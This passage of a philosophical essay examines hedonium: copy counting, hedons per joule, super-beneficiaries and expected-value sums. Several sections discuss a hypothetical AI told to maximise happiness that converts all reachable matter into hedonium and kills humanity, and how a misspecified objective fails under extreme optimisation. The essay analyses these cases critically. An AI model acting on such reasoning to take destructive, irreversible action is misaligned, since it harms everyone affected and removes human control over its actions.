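The test also suggests a way to multiply happiness without using more current. In Bostrom's idealised computer, the size of the signals doesn't affect the computation, so splitting every wire with a sheet of insulation doubles the experience. Nine sheets in every wire would produce ten experiences, and a builder could keep adding sheets until the wires were too thin to work. Many people will find it hard to believe that sheets of plastic could make a blissful mind ten times as valuable, and they might take this as a reason to doubt Duplication.

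Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, suggests that even widely separated copies of a mind could share one set of experiences. This is easier for him to believe because he finds it hard to draw a sharp line between one run of a program and several. He asks, for example, whether we can count an ordinary computer as several by mentally subdividing its wires. Bostrom's insulation does provide a line, but perhaps not one that anybody would expect to matter so much.

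### Fractions of a mind

The second experience could also appear gradually. Suppose someone insulates the computer one component at a time. A single logic gate is too simple to have any experience, so at first there is still only one experience. Once a large enough region has been separate for long enough, part of the experience exists twice. There might be two experiences of the sound of a violin, for example, but only one of the sight of the orchestra.

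Bostrom argues that a computer with unreliable parts might produce a fraction of a mind. Suppose each logic gate gives the right output with a probability of 99%. A program that needs 1,000 gate operations will then run without an error about once in 23,000 attempts. On that run, the computer goes through exactly the same states as a reliable one. With perfectly reliable parts, it would certainly have run the program, but with completely random outputs, it would only have imitated the program by chance. Bostrom thinks it implausible that the whole experience would vanish at some exact level of reliability between these extremes. He concludes that the amount of experience falls smoothly as reliability falls, so a computer might produce 0.85 of a mind.

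This applies only if the gates are unreliable by nature. If each gate has a reliable core that a random switch sometimes disables, and no switch does so during the run, Bostrom counts a whole experience. If some switches do disable their gates but the outputs are right by luck, he says the computer hasn't run the program.

A mind whose quantity of experience falls from 1 to 0.3 notices no difference. Its pain hurts just as much as before, but Bostrom says there is less of it, in the same sense that there is less pain in one person's headache than in two people's identical headaches. One could instead say that it is indeterminate whether the unreliable computer ran the program, but Bostrom replies that we could then adopt fractions as a more precise version of our ordinary concept of a mind.

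If Bostrom is right, asking a machine would not reveal how much happiness it contained. David Chalmers had argued that if chips gradually replaced a person's neurons, and their experience of bright red faded to dull pink, they would surely notice. Since the chips would keep the person's behaviour the same, he concluded that the experience probably wouldn't fade. Bostrom replies that the amount of experience could shrink without any colour becoming duller, so the person would have nothing to notice. A builder who replaced a blissful brain with chips might therefore lose most of the bliss and still get the same reports.

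### Whether an extra copy is worth as much

Duplication is a claim about how many experiences there are, and an extra identical experience might still be worth less than the first. Wei Dai tests this in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* by imagining a hundred identical simulations of our world. They don't affect each other and will stay synchronised until the end of the universe. The organisation that runs them is short of money and has two options.

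- **A:** Shut down 99 of the simulations and keep the last one running.
- **B:** Take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 running and a 99% chance of losing them all.

On average, one simulation survives under either option, so a utilitarian who counts every copy equally should be indifferent. Dai prefers A and expects most people to agree, because extra identical copies don't add much value, in Dai's view, and destroying some does little harm as long as one remains. Dai thinks the same intuition makes us see little value in a universe that an AI has filled with copies of one blissful mind.

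One reader suggested that people choose A simply because they dislike risk. Another pointed out that people avoid risking money because their hundredth dollar is worth less to them than their first. To explain the choice of A this way, we would have to assume that the hundredth copy is worth less than the first, which is the claim in question.

A third reader imagined that somebody else was certain to keep another 50 copies running, and thought it would then seem reasonable to be indifferent between A and B. This doesn't help us choose between the theories. Someone who counts every copy is indifferent as before, and someone who thinks only one copy matters is indifferent because a copy will survive anyway. The same reader's option C, turning off all 100 simulations and having a good time with the money, is more useful. If the other 50 copies are safe, someone who thinks only one copy matters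 should have no objection to C, so anyone who objects must think extra copies have some value.

We could also change the example so that the people in all 100 simulations are in agony. Option A then leaves one simulation in agony for certain, while B gives a 99% chance of ending the agony everywhere. B is far better if extra copies matter little, but the two options are equally bad if every copy matters equally. Someone who chooses A for happy copies but is indifferent for tortured ones is treating pleasure and pain differently, and needs a reason for this besides a theory of copies.

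When a reader mentioned Bostrom's paper, Dai asked whether our preference for A comes from half-believing Unification or from a separate ethical belief that two identical experiences are not worth twice as much as one. The ethical belief is harder for a hedonist to accept, because the argument for giving repeated pleasures equal value applies just as well to simultaneous ones. Dai also admitted that the intuition seems to imply that if identical copies of us exist in other branches of a quantum universe, we shouldn't mind dying in this branch, though most of us would.

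Some people think copies matter less because welfare consists of getting what one wants. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, argue that on this view, two copies of an AI agent with the same goals have the same interests, and these interests don't grow in proportion to the number of copies. They accept that each copy may count separately if welfare depends on experience instead. Their argument works best for goals such as curing a disease, since a single cure satisfies every copy. It works less well for a mind that wants *itself* to be happy, because making one copy happy doesn't give the others what they want.

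### Forty pixels

Kent imagines a dying woman, Alice, whose brain researchers can scan. They can run the same happy simulated life for Alice many times, or run one such life each for many different people. Scanning one brain and copying it would probably take fewer resources, so a utilitarian who counts every run equally should choose Alice. Kent describes two objections. *Replication futility* is the view that running Alice's life many times is no better than running it once. *Replication inferiority* is the weaker view that repeating her life is less good than running the lives of different people. Alice would never remember another run, but Kent says that if someone promised him an extra year of life and then promised to run the same year again elsewhere, his gratitude for the repeat would be muted at best.

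A builder could easily get around a rule that only exact duplicates are worthless. Forty pixels that can each be light or dark form more than a trillion patterns, enough to give each of a trillion copies a slightly different view. Unification seems to have the same loophole, since it merges only experiences that are exactly alike. Varying forty pixels that the minds might hardly notice would raise the total from one experience to a trillion.

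Kent thinks that such tiny differences can't matter so much. If a second identical life adds nothing, a second life with one briefly discoloured pixel should add almost nothing. But applying this idea requires a way to measure how similar two lives are and a rule for how quickly value falls as they become more alike. Kent has neither, and he warns that people could use such a measure to belittle groups they dislike by saying that all the members are the same. A supporter of Unification could instead say that the trillion minds have different views but share a single feeling of bliss. They would then have to explain how one part of an experience can exist only once while the rest exists many times.

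### Recordings and reinterpretations

Armstrong mentions two further problems with copying, which he calls minor quibbles. One is that running the same program everywhere might amount to running it once and playing a recording of it everywhere else. Few people think that playing back a recording of someone's brain activity makes that person happy again. Bostrom's test, like Chalmers's conditions for running a program, distinguishes a second computer from a recording because only the computer would respond if its inputs changed, although in hedonium they never do.

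Armstrong's other problem is about reinterpretation. He thinks a program's symbols mean happiness only if any scheme that reads them as suffering would have to be much more complicated. Suppose the program takes up a million bits and the simplest such scheme takes up ten million. An analyst looking at one copy would reject the scheme as contrived because it is ten times as long as the program. But a trillion copies take up a billion billion bits, so an analyst looking at all of them could no longer reject the scheme for its length.

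This second problem seems to depend on measuring the copies by how much space they take up. If we instead measure them by the length of their shortest description, a trillion copies need only about 40 more bits than one, to add the instruction "run this a trillion times", and the scheme is as contrived as before. But a hedonist who gives this answer admits that the extra copies contain almost no new information, and a supporter of Unification will ask why they should add any happiness.

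| View | Experiences in a trillion identical copies | Total value if one copy is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication, with every copy counting equally | A trillion | A trillion |
| Duplication, with extra copies counting for less | A trillion | Between 1 and a trillion, depending on the discount |
| Unification | One | 1 |
| Unification, if the same state already exists elsewhere | One | 1, but the builder has added nothing |

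Builders who aren't sure which view is true may still act as if every copy counts. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that each copy is worth 1 unit, and a 90% chance that all the copies together are worth 1 unit. The expected value of making a trillion copies is then about 100 billion units. By the same calculation, even someone who thinks Unification is probably true has a very strong reason not to copy a mind in pain.

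### Hedons per joule

To turn a number of copies into an amount of happiness, we need a figure for how much pleasure each one produces. In his post on Reflective Disequilibrium, Shulman calls a unit of pleasure a hedon and a unit of pain a dolor. He estimates the value of a colonised galaxy, for a hedonistic utilitarian, by multiplying the energy we expect it to spend on hedonium by the number of hedons per joule, then subtracting the energy we expect it to spend on dolorium multiplied by the number of dolors per joule. In symbols, the total is

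*E*(hedonium) × *H* − *E*(dolorium) × *D*,

where each *E* is an expected amount of energy, *H* is hedons per joule and *D* is dolors per joule. The formula leaves out ordinary human and animal life as negligible.

Suppose a civilisation uses 90 joules for hedonium for every 10 it uses for dolorium, and that *H* (pleasure per joule) and *D* (pain per joule) are both 2. The total is 180 − 20 = 160. If pain needs only a tenth as much energy as pleasure, *D* is 20 and the total is 180 − 200 = −20. The civilisation then does more harm than good, even though it uses nine times as much energy for hedonium as for dolorium.

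One of Shulman's readers warned that the two amounts of energy might rise together. If powerful groups wanted to make hedonium, their rivals could threaten to make dolorium to extort resources from them. If nobody powerful cared about pleasure or pain, people would have little reason to make hedonium or dolorium.

### Whether pain needs less energy

Shulman expects *H* and *D* to be equal. Pleasure and pain may both need connections to memory, decision-making and conscious reflection, and he sees no reason why these should use more energy for one than for the other. He accepts that people's worst pains may be stronger than their best pleasures, but attributes this to evolution. A deadly injury reduces an animal's number of offspring far more than a single act of sex can increase it, so animals evolved to find injury very painful. The builder of hedonium doesn't have to motivate an animal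 and can set pleasure to its maximum.

In the comments, a reader whom Shulman addresses as Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so there may also be far more ways to be in pain than to feel pleasure. Stimulating nerves can easily cause horrific pain, while pleasure is hard to cause. The reader explained this in terms of entropy, a measure of disorder, noting that a clock can be broken in many more ways than it can work. If pleasure similarly requires a highly ordered state, it will take more resources to create and maintain than pain.

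Shulman replied that evolution had good reasons to connect pain with malfunction. Burns and heavy pressure affect a particular part of the body and are easy to detect, so a fairly direct connection from certain nerves to pain is useful. Animals have more trouble detecting what is good for them, so the route to pleasure is less direct. A designer doesn't have to copy either arrangement. This seems a good answer for a mind cut off from the world, because a program for agony requires as exact an arrangement of a computer's memory as a program for bliss, and a computer with random memory would almost certainly run neither.

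Gwern then asked about minds that are connected to the world and know the truth about it. If such a mind is happy only when the world is in a good state, someone has to create that state, which takes a great deal of order. For example, it is harder to please someone with true news of a thriving city than to distress them with true news of a ruined one. Hedonium would avoid this requirement if it consisted of a bare feeling, but might not if it had to be pleased about something real.

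Magnus Vinding, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, objects that Shulman assumes the symmetry without defending it. Some followers of Epicurus held that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If they were right, nothing is better than being completely undisturbed, so pain has no opposite of the kind Shulman needs. Hedonium would then be a perfectly calm mind, and if such a mind is no better than no mind at all, *H* is zero. Vinding cites the meditator Roger Thisdell, who reports many states of unusually intense bliss but denies that pleasure is a positive good. Thisdell's testimony can't settle the question, since other people who have felt great pleasure are sure it was good.

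Even if *H* and *D* were equal, they would account only for the energy used to run the hardware. Knutsson (2017), replying to Shulman, points out that pain-producing hardware might still be easier or cheaper to build.

### What a hedon would be

Knutsson's main objection is that nobody has said what a hedon is. He asks us to imagine units of fear and pride, called fearons and pridons, and to say whether a joule could produce more of one than the other. We can't say, because we don't know what counts as one fearon or how much pride would equal it. Knutsson thinks we may be in the same position with pleasure and pain. Shulman says the symmetry between pleasure and pain seems to hold if we look at how people choose between options and how many neurons are involved. But to compare the neurons needed for equal amounts of pleasure and pain, we must first know which amounts are equal.

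Moen (2012), in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, tries to show that pleasure and pain are at least comparable. Developing Kagan's comparison with loudness, he argues that they are opposite sides of a single dimension of experience. Someone who keeps eating bread might enjoy the first four slices, feel neutral about the next two and find any after the seventh painful. It seems natural to describe this as moving down one scale. Moen rejects Jeremy Bentham's view that all our sensations feed into a separate overall level of pleasure. If you eat chocolate while pinching your finger, you can feel a mild pleasure and a mild pain at once, in different parts of your experience. His theory allows for this because each part can have its own position on the scale.

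If Moen is right, it makes sense to ask whether one experience is more pleasant than another, but a ranking isn't enough to calculate a total. Suppose we rank three pleasures as mild, moderate and intense. We could score them 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 10 and 100, and both sets of scores would fit the ranking, but two moderate pleasures add up to more than one intense pleasure with the first set and less with the second. Moen also admits that the zero point is puzzling, since it is unclear how an experience at zero differs from one that isn't on the scale at all.

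A single scale wouldn't make the two rates equal either. A thermometer measures hot and cold on one scale, but warming a room by ten degrees can take a very different amount of energy than cooling it by ten.

**Just-noticeable differences.** A hedon, or unit of pleasure, could be defined as the smallest difference in pleasure that someone can notice. An experimenter could perhaps measure this in people, though it is hard to see how anyone would measure it in a fish. Knutsson worries that an optimiser could satisfy the definition without producing much pleasure in the sense that matters to us. Suppose two minds can feel anything from nothing to the same peak of joy, but one can distinguish 10 steps in that range and the other 10,000. The second mind then has a thousand times as many hedons at its peak. A builder could therefore increase the total number of hedons without making minds happier,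 by making them better at noticing tiny differences.

Happiness might be easier to count if pleasure came in natural pieces. Pruss (2016) argues that it does, at least over time. He describes a case in which pleasure is continuous and shows that the case contradicts some simple principles for comparing how much pleasure different lives contain. He concludes that any pleasure that lasts must consist of a finite number of pieces. We could then count the pieces in a minute of bliss, but we would still need to know how much pleasure each contained, since a piece of ecstasy is presumably worth more than a piece of contentment.

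The lack of a unit also makes moral disagreements hard to identify. In the earlier example, the total fell to −20 when pain needed a tenth as much energy as pleasure. It also falls to −20 if both need the same energy but someone thinks a unit of pain matters ten times as much as a unit of pleasure. Shulman suggests distinguishing traditional utilitarians from those who give more weight to pain by asking how much hedonium they would accept in exchange for some dolorium. Knutsson objects that two people could give different answers because they disagree about ethics or because they disagree about engineering, and we couldn't tell which from their answers.

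### The largest sum or the greatest intensity

A hedonistic utilitarian wants the largest sum of pleasure, which may not come from the most intense pleasure. Knutsson says it is an open question whether the best hardware would combine its hedons into one intense experience or spread them across many milder ones. Vinding notes that the most efficient pleasure might even be extremely faint.

Which mind yields the most happiness for a given amount of energy depends partly on how we count copies. Suppose the same energy can run either one ecstatic mind with 100 hedons or 1,000 identical, mildly contented minds with 1 hedon each. If Duplication is true and every copy counts equally, the contented minds are ten times as good. If Unification is true, the contented minds share a single experience worth 1 hedon, and the ecstatic mind is a hundred times as good. A builder who accepted Unification could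 still try to make the contented minds count separately by giving each a slightly different view. Ten black-or-white pixels would be enough, since they can form 1,024 patterns.

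## What the problem means for maximising the welfare of a population

Human beings are unlikely to be the design that yields the most pleasure per joule. Evolution shaped us to survive and have children, and most of the energy in our food goes into running a body. A total hedonistic utilitarian therefore seems committed to taking our resources and using them for hedonium.

*Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Häggström, 2014) discusses a scenario from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Suppose we build a very powerful AI and tell it to do whatever is morally right, and the right action is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might convert all the matter it can reach into hedonium. Simulating existing human brains isn't the most efficient way to make pleasure, so Bostrom thinks "a likely consequence is that we all die".

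Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes two possibilities. The first, of which he is sceptical, is that any sufficiently intelligent being would discover the moral truth and act on it. If that truth is hedonistic utilitarianism, building such an AI would doom us whatever goal we gave it. The second is that an AI keeps the goal its designers choose, in which case they have to decide whether to do what is best for humanity or what is best for the universe. They also have to define happiness, because an AI told to "maximise happiness" has only their definition, whereas one that had discovered the whole moral truth would presumably know which states are pleasant.

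### The utility monster

In 1974, Nozick imagined utility monsters, beings that gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarianism seems to require that we all "be sacrificed in the monster's maw". Parfit answered that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life. But he pointed out that it is easy to imagine millions of extra lives, which could have the same effect on total welfare.

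In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) replace "utility monster" with the politer "super-beneficiary", defined as a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". They list many ways a digital mind could become one. For example, it might think thousands of times faster than we do, need much less energy, or be free of the boredom and tolerance that wear down human pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom say that once such beings exist, a simple utilitarian would want us to give them all our resources and let humanity perish as soon as we were no longer useful.

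*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom confuse two ways digital minds could outweigh us. Their definition is about how much welfare an individual gets from its resources, but the first advantage they list is that digital minds can multiply quickly. The difference matters for hedonium because a blissful mind on the scale of a mouse might have much less welfare than a person, but if a trillion of them could run on the energy one person uses, their combined welfare could still outweigh ours. Hedonium could therefore replace humanity even if none of its minds were better off than a happy human.

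Shulman and Bostrom do not specify the best size for a mind. If welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, the greatest total welfare comes from vast numbers of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, from a few very large ones. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if minds of human size turned out to be the most efficient.

Also unlike Nozick's utility monster, hedonium does not exist yet, so refusing to make it deprives nobody. A utilitarian who adds up pleasure regardless of whose it is sees no difference between this and refusing to feed the monster, but many other people do.

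### What experts expect

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked experts how important super-beneficiaries were likely to be. The 67 people they surveyed in February and March 2025 included 18 researchers on digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience), 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics.

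Respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be an AI system based on machine learning, created by 2040. They estimated what share of digital minds' welfare ten years later would come from minds with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. The most common answer was 0% and the median was 7.5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 23.1%.

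Some doubters thought ten years was too short for the necessary breakthroughs. Others saw no commercial reason to build such minds, since many small systems would be cheaper and more useful. Some suspected that extra computing power would bring finer distinctions between feelings without much more happiness. A few questioned whether "1,000 times the welfare of a human" means anything, a doubt similar to Knutsson's complaint that nobody has defined a hedon. By contrast, some respondents said utilitarians might create super-beneficiaries on purpose. Some expected an all-or-nothing outcome, since even a few such minds could account for most of the welfare in existence.

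The low median isn't much evidence against hedonium. The question covered only ten years, and a mind that is possible may not be profitable to build. Caviola and Saad also told respondents to ignore digital minds with much less welfare capacity than a human, which excludes hedonium made of very small minds. But the sample probably over-represented people who already thought digital minds were important, so a broader group might have been even more sceptical.

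### Sparing the Milky Way

Bostrom is reluctant to sacrifice humanity for hedonium. As a compromise, he suggests letting the AI convert almost all of the accessible universe except a small preserve, "say the Milky Way". A hundred billion galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure, while humans and other animals would have one galaxy to thrive in for billions of years. Bostrom is inclined to prefer this plan, and thinks someone who chooses it can still give morality great weight.

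Häggström disagrees. The two plans differ only in what they do with the Milky Way. He supposes that the preserve might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings, whereas hedonium in the same space might hold 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. On the total view, choosing the preserve would mean giving up a billion trillion happy beings for every one we kept. He says this would be far worse than any other immoral act on our planet.

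Bostrom defends the preserve by arguing that the loss is a tiny fraction of the total. Häggström compares this to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. He still shares Bostrom's preference, but admits that he doesn't know what he would do if the choice were his.

I think Häggström is right that the total view doesn't support this compromise. The view adds up happiness, so a given amount counts the same however much happiness there is elsewhere. Anyone who wants to keep the preserve must care about something besides the total.

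A utilitarian could still agree to a preserve as part of a bargain. Shulman and Bostrom describe a policy that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. The utilitarian would find this about 99.99% as good as their favourite outcome, and humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because even 0.01% would make them extremely rich. If each side would otherwise have an even chance of getting everything, the utilitarian could expect only about half of the best possible total without an agreement, so both sides gain by agreeing. On HedWeb, Pearce considers a similar arrangement, in which a sea of hedonium surrounds the region where existing beings live. He adds that negative utilitarians would not object as long as nobody created more experience below "hedonic zero".

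Häggström's objection and the bargain both rest on the assumption that the hedonium is happy. If it feels nothing, the preserve holds all the happiness in the universe, and the universe would have value only because of the choice that Häggström calls hugely immoral.

### Putting the doubt into the sum

Suppose that one unit of resources produces 1 unit of happiness when we spend it on ordinary good lives. If we spend it on hedonium, it produces *k* units when the chosen pattern really is happy. There is a chance *p* that the pattern is happy and a chance *q* that it suffers just as intensely. Otherwise it feels nothing. The expected happiness from each unit of resources is then

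*p* × *k* − *q* × *k* = (*p* − *q*)*k*.

A risk-neutral maximiser, who cares only about the expected total, prefers hedonium whenever (*p* − *q*)*k* is greater than 1.

| Chance it is happy (*p*) | Chance it suffers (*q*) | Advantage (*k*) | Expected happiness | What the maximiser prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 3 | 1.5 | Hedonium |
| 1% | 0.1% | 100 | 0.9 | Ordinary lives |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 9,000 | Hedonium |
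| 1% | 1% | 1,000,000 | 0 | Ordinary lives |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1,000,000 | −1,000 | Ordinary lives |

In the third row, the converted universe has a 98.9% chance of feeling nothing, yet the maximiser still considers hedonium 9,000 times as good as ordinary lives. Doubts about whether a design is happy therefore won't stop the maximiser unless *p* and *q* are extremely close. With an advantage of a million, *p* has to exceed *q* by only one in a million.

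If *q* is larger than *p*, however, a greater advantage makes hedonium worse. The maximiser needs some reason to think that the pattern is more likely to be happy than to suffer, and for some designs such a reason may be hard to find. A reinforcement-learning loop that never makes choices works equally well with all its signs reversed. Someone might be certain that such a loop feels something but have no idea whether it is bliss or agony, in which case *p* and *q* are both 50% and the expected happiness is zero.

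The formula also assumes that a failed design suffers as intensely as a successful one feels pleasure. This may be too pessimistic, because a builder aiming for bliss wouldn't have optimised the design for pain, and a mistake might produce only mild discomfort. But if the mistake reversed the sign, it could produce agony as intense as the intended bliss. The formula also relies on the symmetry between pleasure and pain that Knutsson and the Center for Reducing Suffering question.

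The sum can also weight pain more heavily than pleasure. If each unit of pain counts ten times as much, the third row of the table becomes (1% − 10 × 0.1%) × 1,000,000, which is zero. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue that severe suffering on an astronomical scale is a risk comparable to human extinction, and that many different value systems share an interest in preventing it. People who disagree about how good hedonium would be could therefore still agree to rule out any design with a substantial *q*.

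### What Armstrong's argument does to the numbers

If Armstrong is right that happiness needs grounding, *p* is very low for the simplest designs. A builder can raise *p* by making the minds and their surroundings richer, but this takes resources, so *k* falls.

An example from Shulman and Bostrom gives a rough idea of what *k* might be for richer minds. They imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten humanlike digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of life instead of one, so *k* is 120 if these minds are as happy as people with good lives. If a builder thinks there is a 90% chance that they are happy and a 5% chance that they suffer, their expected happiness is (0.90 − 0.05) × 120 = 102.

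The simple loop in the third row of the table scored 9,000, so a maximiser would choose it over the richer minds despite a 99% chance that it isn't happy. Armstrong's argument would have to be very convincing to change this. He thinks that ungrounded symbols can be neither happy nor suffering, so his argument lowers both *p* and *q*. If it cuts both to a hundredth of their previous values, the loop scores 90 and the richer minds score slightly higher.

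Even then, the maximiser doesn't go back to ordinary human lives, which score only 1. Armstrong's argument has more effect on what replaces us than on whether we are replaced. The result might be a huge population of digital people who remember, explore and make mistakes. The case for replacement would nearly disappear only if grounding took far more energy than running the mind itself. If each mind needed its own world, and that world used a hundred times as much energy as the mind, the score of 102 would fall to about 1.

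### Mixing designs

A builder who isn't sure which design works could use several. Suppose there are a hundred designs, each with a 50% chance of being happy, a 10% chance of suffering and an advantage of 10. Each has an expected happiness of (0.5 − 0.1) × 10 = 4 per unit of resources, so dividing the resources equally among all hundred gives the same expected total as using only one.

The range of likely outcomes is very different. With one design everywhere, the universe ends up at +10, 0 or −10. If the builder uses a hundred designs whose successes are independent, about 50 will be happy, 40 will feel nothing and 10 will suffer, so the result will be close to 4. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is

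*k* × √(*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²),

which is about 6.6 for a single design. For a hundred independent designs it is a tenth of that, about 0.66.

A risk-neutral maximiser doesn't care about the spread of possible outcomes, and would put all its resources into one design if that design looked even slightly better than the others. People who do care about the spread might still disagree about mixing designs. Mixing a hundred designs almost eliminates the 10% chance of a universe full of agony, but makes it 99.997% likely that at least one design suffers. Someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst possible outcome should mix, while someone who thinks that no amount of bliss can justify creating agony should build none of them.

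Real designs wouldn't fail independently of one another. If computationalism is false, every design that runs on a computer might fail, however many the builder tries. To guard against that, the builder would need to include some hardware that copies the brain's physical structure, or even some living tissue.

### When the optimiser is too good

An AI told to maximise happiness would search for the design that scored highest on its definition of happiness, and this search can make *p* smaller than it would be for a design picked at random. Carlsmith discusses this problem as "extremal Goodhart". Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it.

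Suppose the AI's score for a mind is its real pleasure plus an error. Among humanlike minds, real pleasure ranges from 0 to 100 and the error is never more than 1, so the highest-scoring mind is the happiest or close to it. Now suppose the AI searches every possible arrangement of matter. Real pleasure still can't exceed 100, but for some strange arrangements the error reaches 1,000. One of these will get the highest score, and because that score is mostly error, it is no reason to think the arrangement feels anything. A definition that passed every human test could therefore fail when a powerful AI applies it.

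Carlsmith reads Yudkowsky as arguing, broadly, that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values tends to produce something worthless. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky imagines an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and says that if someone starts to mutate it, the value of what an AI creates from it "falls off rapidly". Carlsmith asks why this should apply only to AIs. Two groups of classical utilitarians might develop slightly different conceptions of perfect pleasure, which he calls hedonium-1 and hedonium-2. Each group might then see the other's universe as no better than one full of paperclips.

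Carlsmith doesn't endorse this bleak picture. He says the argument isn't conclusive because it doesn't explain when and why a slightly wrong measure stops tracking the true value. He also cites Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific kinds of error, such as leaving out consciousness altogether. He thinks plenty of people with slightly different values from his would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. He attributes much of the danger to the assumption that a single agent will have complete control, which would be alarming whether that agent was an AI or a person.

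Whether a small mistake in defining hedonium would ruin the result probably depends on the kind of mistake. If one definition specifies calm bliss and another specifies ecstasy, supporters of each can admit that the other state is pleasant, and the wrong choice might waste half the possible value. The loss is much greater if the definitions disagree about what makes a state pleasant at all, as felt-quality and attitude theories do, because a universe filled with hedonium under one definition might then contain no pleasure under the other.

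### How narrow the best futures are

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in a series published by the research organisation Forethought on improving the future if humanity survives, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask more broadly how easy it would be to miss most of the value the future could have. They call a future "mostly great" if it has more than half the value of the best one we could realistically achieve. A future falls short of this if a 50–50 gamble between that best future and extinction would be better.

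One possible future is a universe full of "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. If knowledge, friendship and achievement are also good for us, this future might lose almost everything of value. But if only conscious experience matters, a future full of friendship and achievement might waste resources that could have supported happiness machines. Someone who doesn't know which theory of welfare is true therefore can't safely choose either future.

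Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, so that one very low score makes the total value low. In a simple model with five independent factors, each equally likely to have any score between 0 and 1, the average score on each factor is 0.5. The average value of a future is only about 0.03, and even a future better than three-quarters of the others has a value of just 0.034. A universe of identical blissful minds would score very well on happiness but perhaps close to zero on diversity.

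A hedonist can reject diversity as a factor, but the target is still narrow. On a view that values each additional unit of resources equally, as total utilitarianism does, there is some best way to use a small parcel of matter, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill say this best use might be a whole planet with a long history or a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. They expect the best arrangements to be far better than almost all others, which is also why *k* might be very large. People who argue for hedonium because it could be a million times better than ordinary life should therefore expect most near misses to be only a tiny fraction as good as hedonium.

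A small fraction of an enormous value can still be large. A commenter in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that describing futures as fractions of the best one can make them sound barren or hollow when they aren't. Our world, even without its pain, might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value that is possible. People living happily in the Milky Way preserve would have no reason to think their lives nearly worthless.

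### Waiting

A maximiser who accepts all this might still want to put off building hedonium. Suppose a single design has a 50% chance of being happy, a 10% chance of suffering and an advantage of 10. Building it now has an expected value of 4 per unit of resources. If researchers could first find out for certain what it felt, the maximiser would build it only if it was happy and otherwise keep ordinary lives, which would raise the expected value to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. The research would therefore be worth doing if it used less than about 27% of the resources.

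The gain from waiting depends on whether research can settle the question. If no test could ever distinguish a happy loop from an empty one, waiting would only delay the gamble. But researchers might be able to rule out suffering without learning exactly what pleasure is. If the 10% chance of suffering became a chance of feeling nothing, that alone would raise the expected value from 4 to 5.

Waiting also preserves the ability to correct mistakes. If the builders turned themselves into hedonium, nobody would be left to notice if it didn't work. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that the first people to settle space could capture almost all the resources that will ever be available to us, and that the first generation able to make its values permanent might do so before it had thought them through. A cautious builder could make a small amount of hedonium and leave people outside it who could switch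 it off, although they would need a good reason to do so if it turned out to be happy.

### Giving weight to several moral theories

The forum essay *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* argues that maximising pleasure has so far been a good way to produce happy lives only because nothing but living things can feel pleasure. Technology could make it possible to produce pleasure without happy lives. The most efficient source of pleasure might be a repeating loop of the moment when someone's girlfriend accepts his proposal, without the relationship that led up to it, or even an excitable butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold.

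The essay uses an analogy to answer the reply that pleasure may turn out to require something like a human life. Suppose someone says that GDP is what fundamentally matters, but agrees that we shouldn't maximise it if it were no longer correlated with people's welfare. That person really cares about welfare. Similarly, anyone who would be horrified by a universe of blissful butterflies already cares about something besides pleasure, even if such butterflies are impossible.

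In the comments, a hedonistic utilitarian called this the most compelling criticism they had seen. They said they would think for a long time before turning the universe into any sort of hedonium, because they weren't certain of their moral theory. Even if they were, they wouldn't force a future on people who would reject it. They also expected the happiest possible universe to contain interconnected minds with immensely rich experiences, assuming that larger minds get more happiness from each unit of computing power. Another reader concluded that we needn't worry much about hedonistic utilitarians, even if we should worry about the theory. The essayist accepted that it was an open question how closely any actual person resembled the hedonistic utilitarians they feared.

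This reply is reassuring about people, but it doesn't cover an AI told only to maximise happiness. Moral doubt and respect for others restrain the commenter, and the AI would have neither unless its designers included them.

Moral uncertainty may not stop us from favouring hedonium, because the result depends on how we compare moral theories. Suppose someone has 10% confidence in a theory that values hedonium at 9,000 and ordinary lives at 1, and 90% confidence in a theory that values hedonium at 0 and ordinary lives at 1. If we average these values, weighted by confidence, hedonium scores 900 and ordinary lives score 1. If we first rescale each theory so that its worse option scores 0 and its better option scores 1, hedonium scores 0.1 and ordinary lives score 0.9.

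Moorhouse and MacAskill show that rescaling, though it seems fairer, can have odd results. Suppose we give every theory the same scale, from extinction at 0 to the best achievable future at 1. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Rescaling implies that this discovery should have made us give less than a billionth as much weight to theories that value every extra galaxy, at least when we were choosing between small, familiar options. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this absurd. They tentatively conclude that when all the options are better than extinction, theories with no upper limit on value should usually have more influence, which would favour hedonium.

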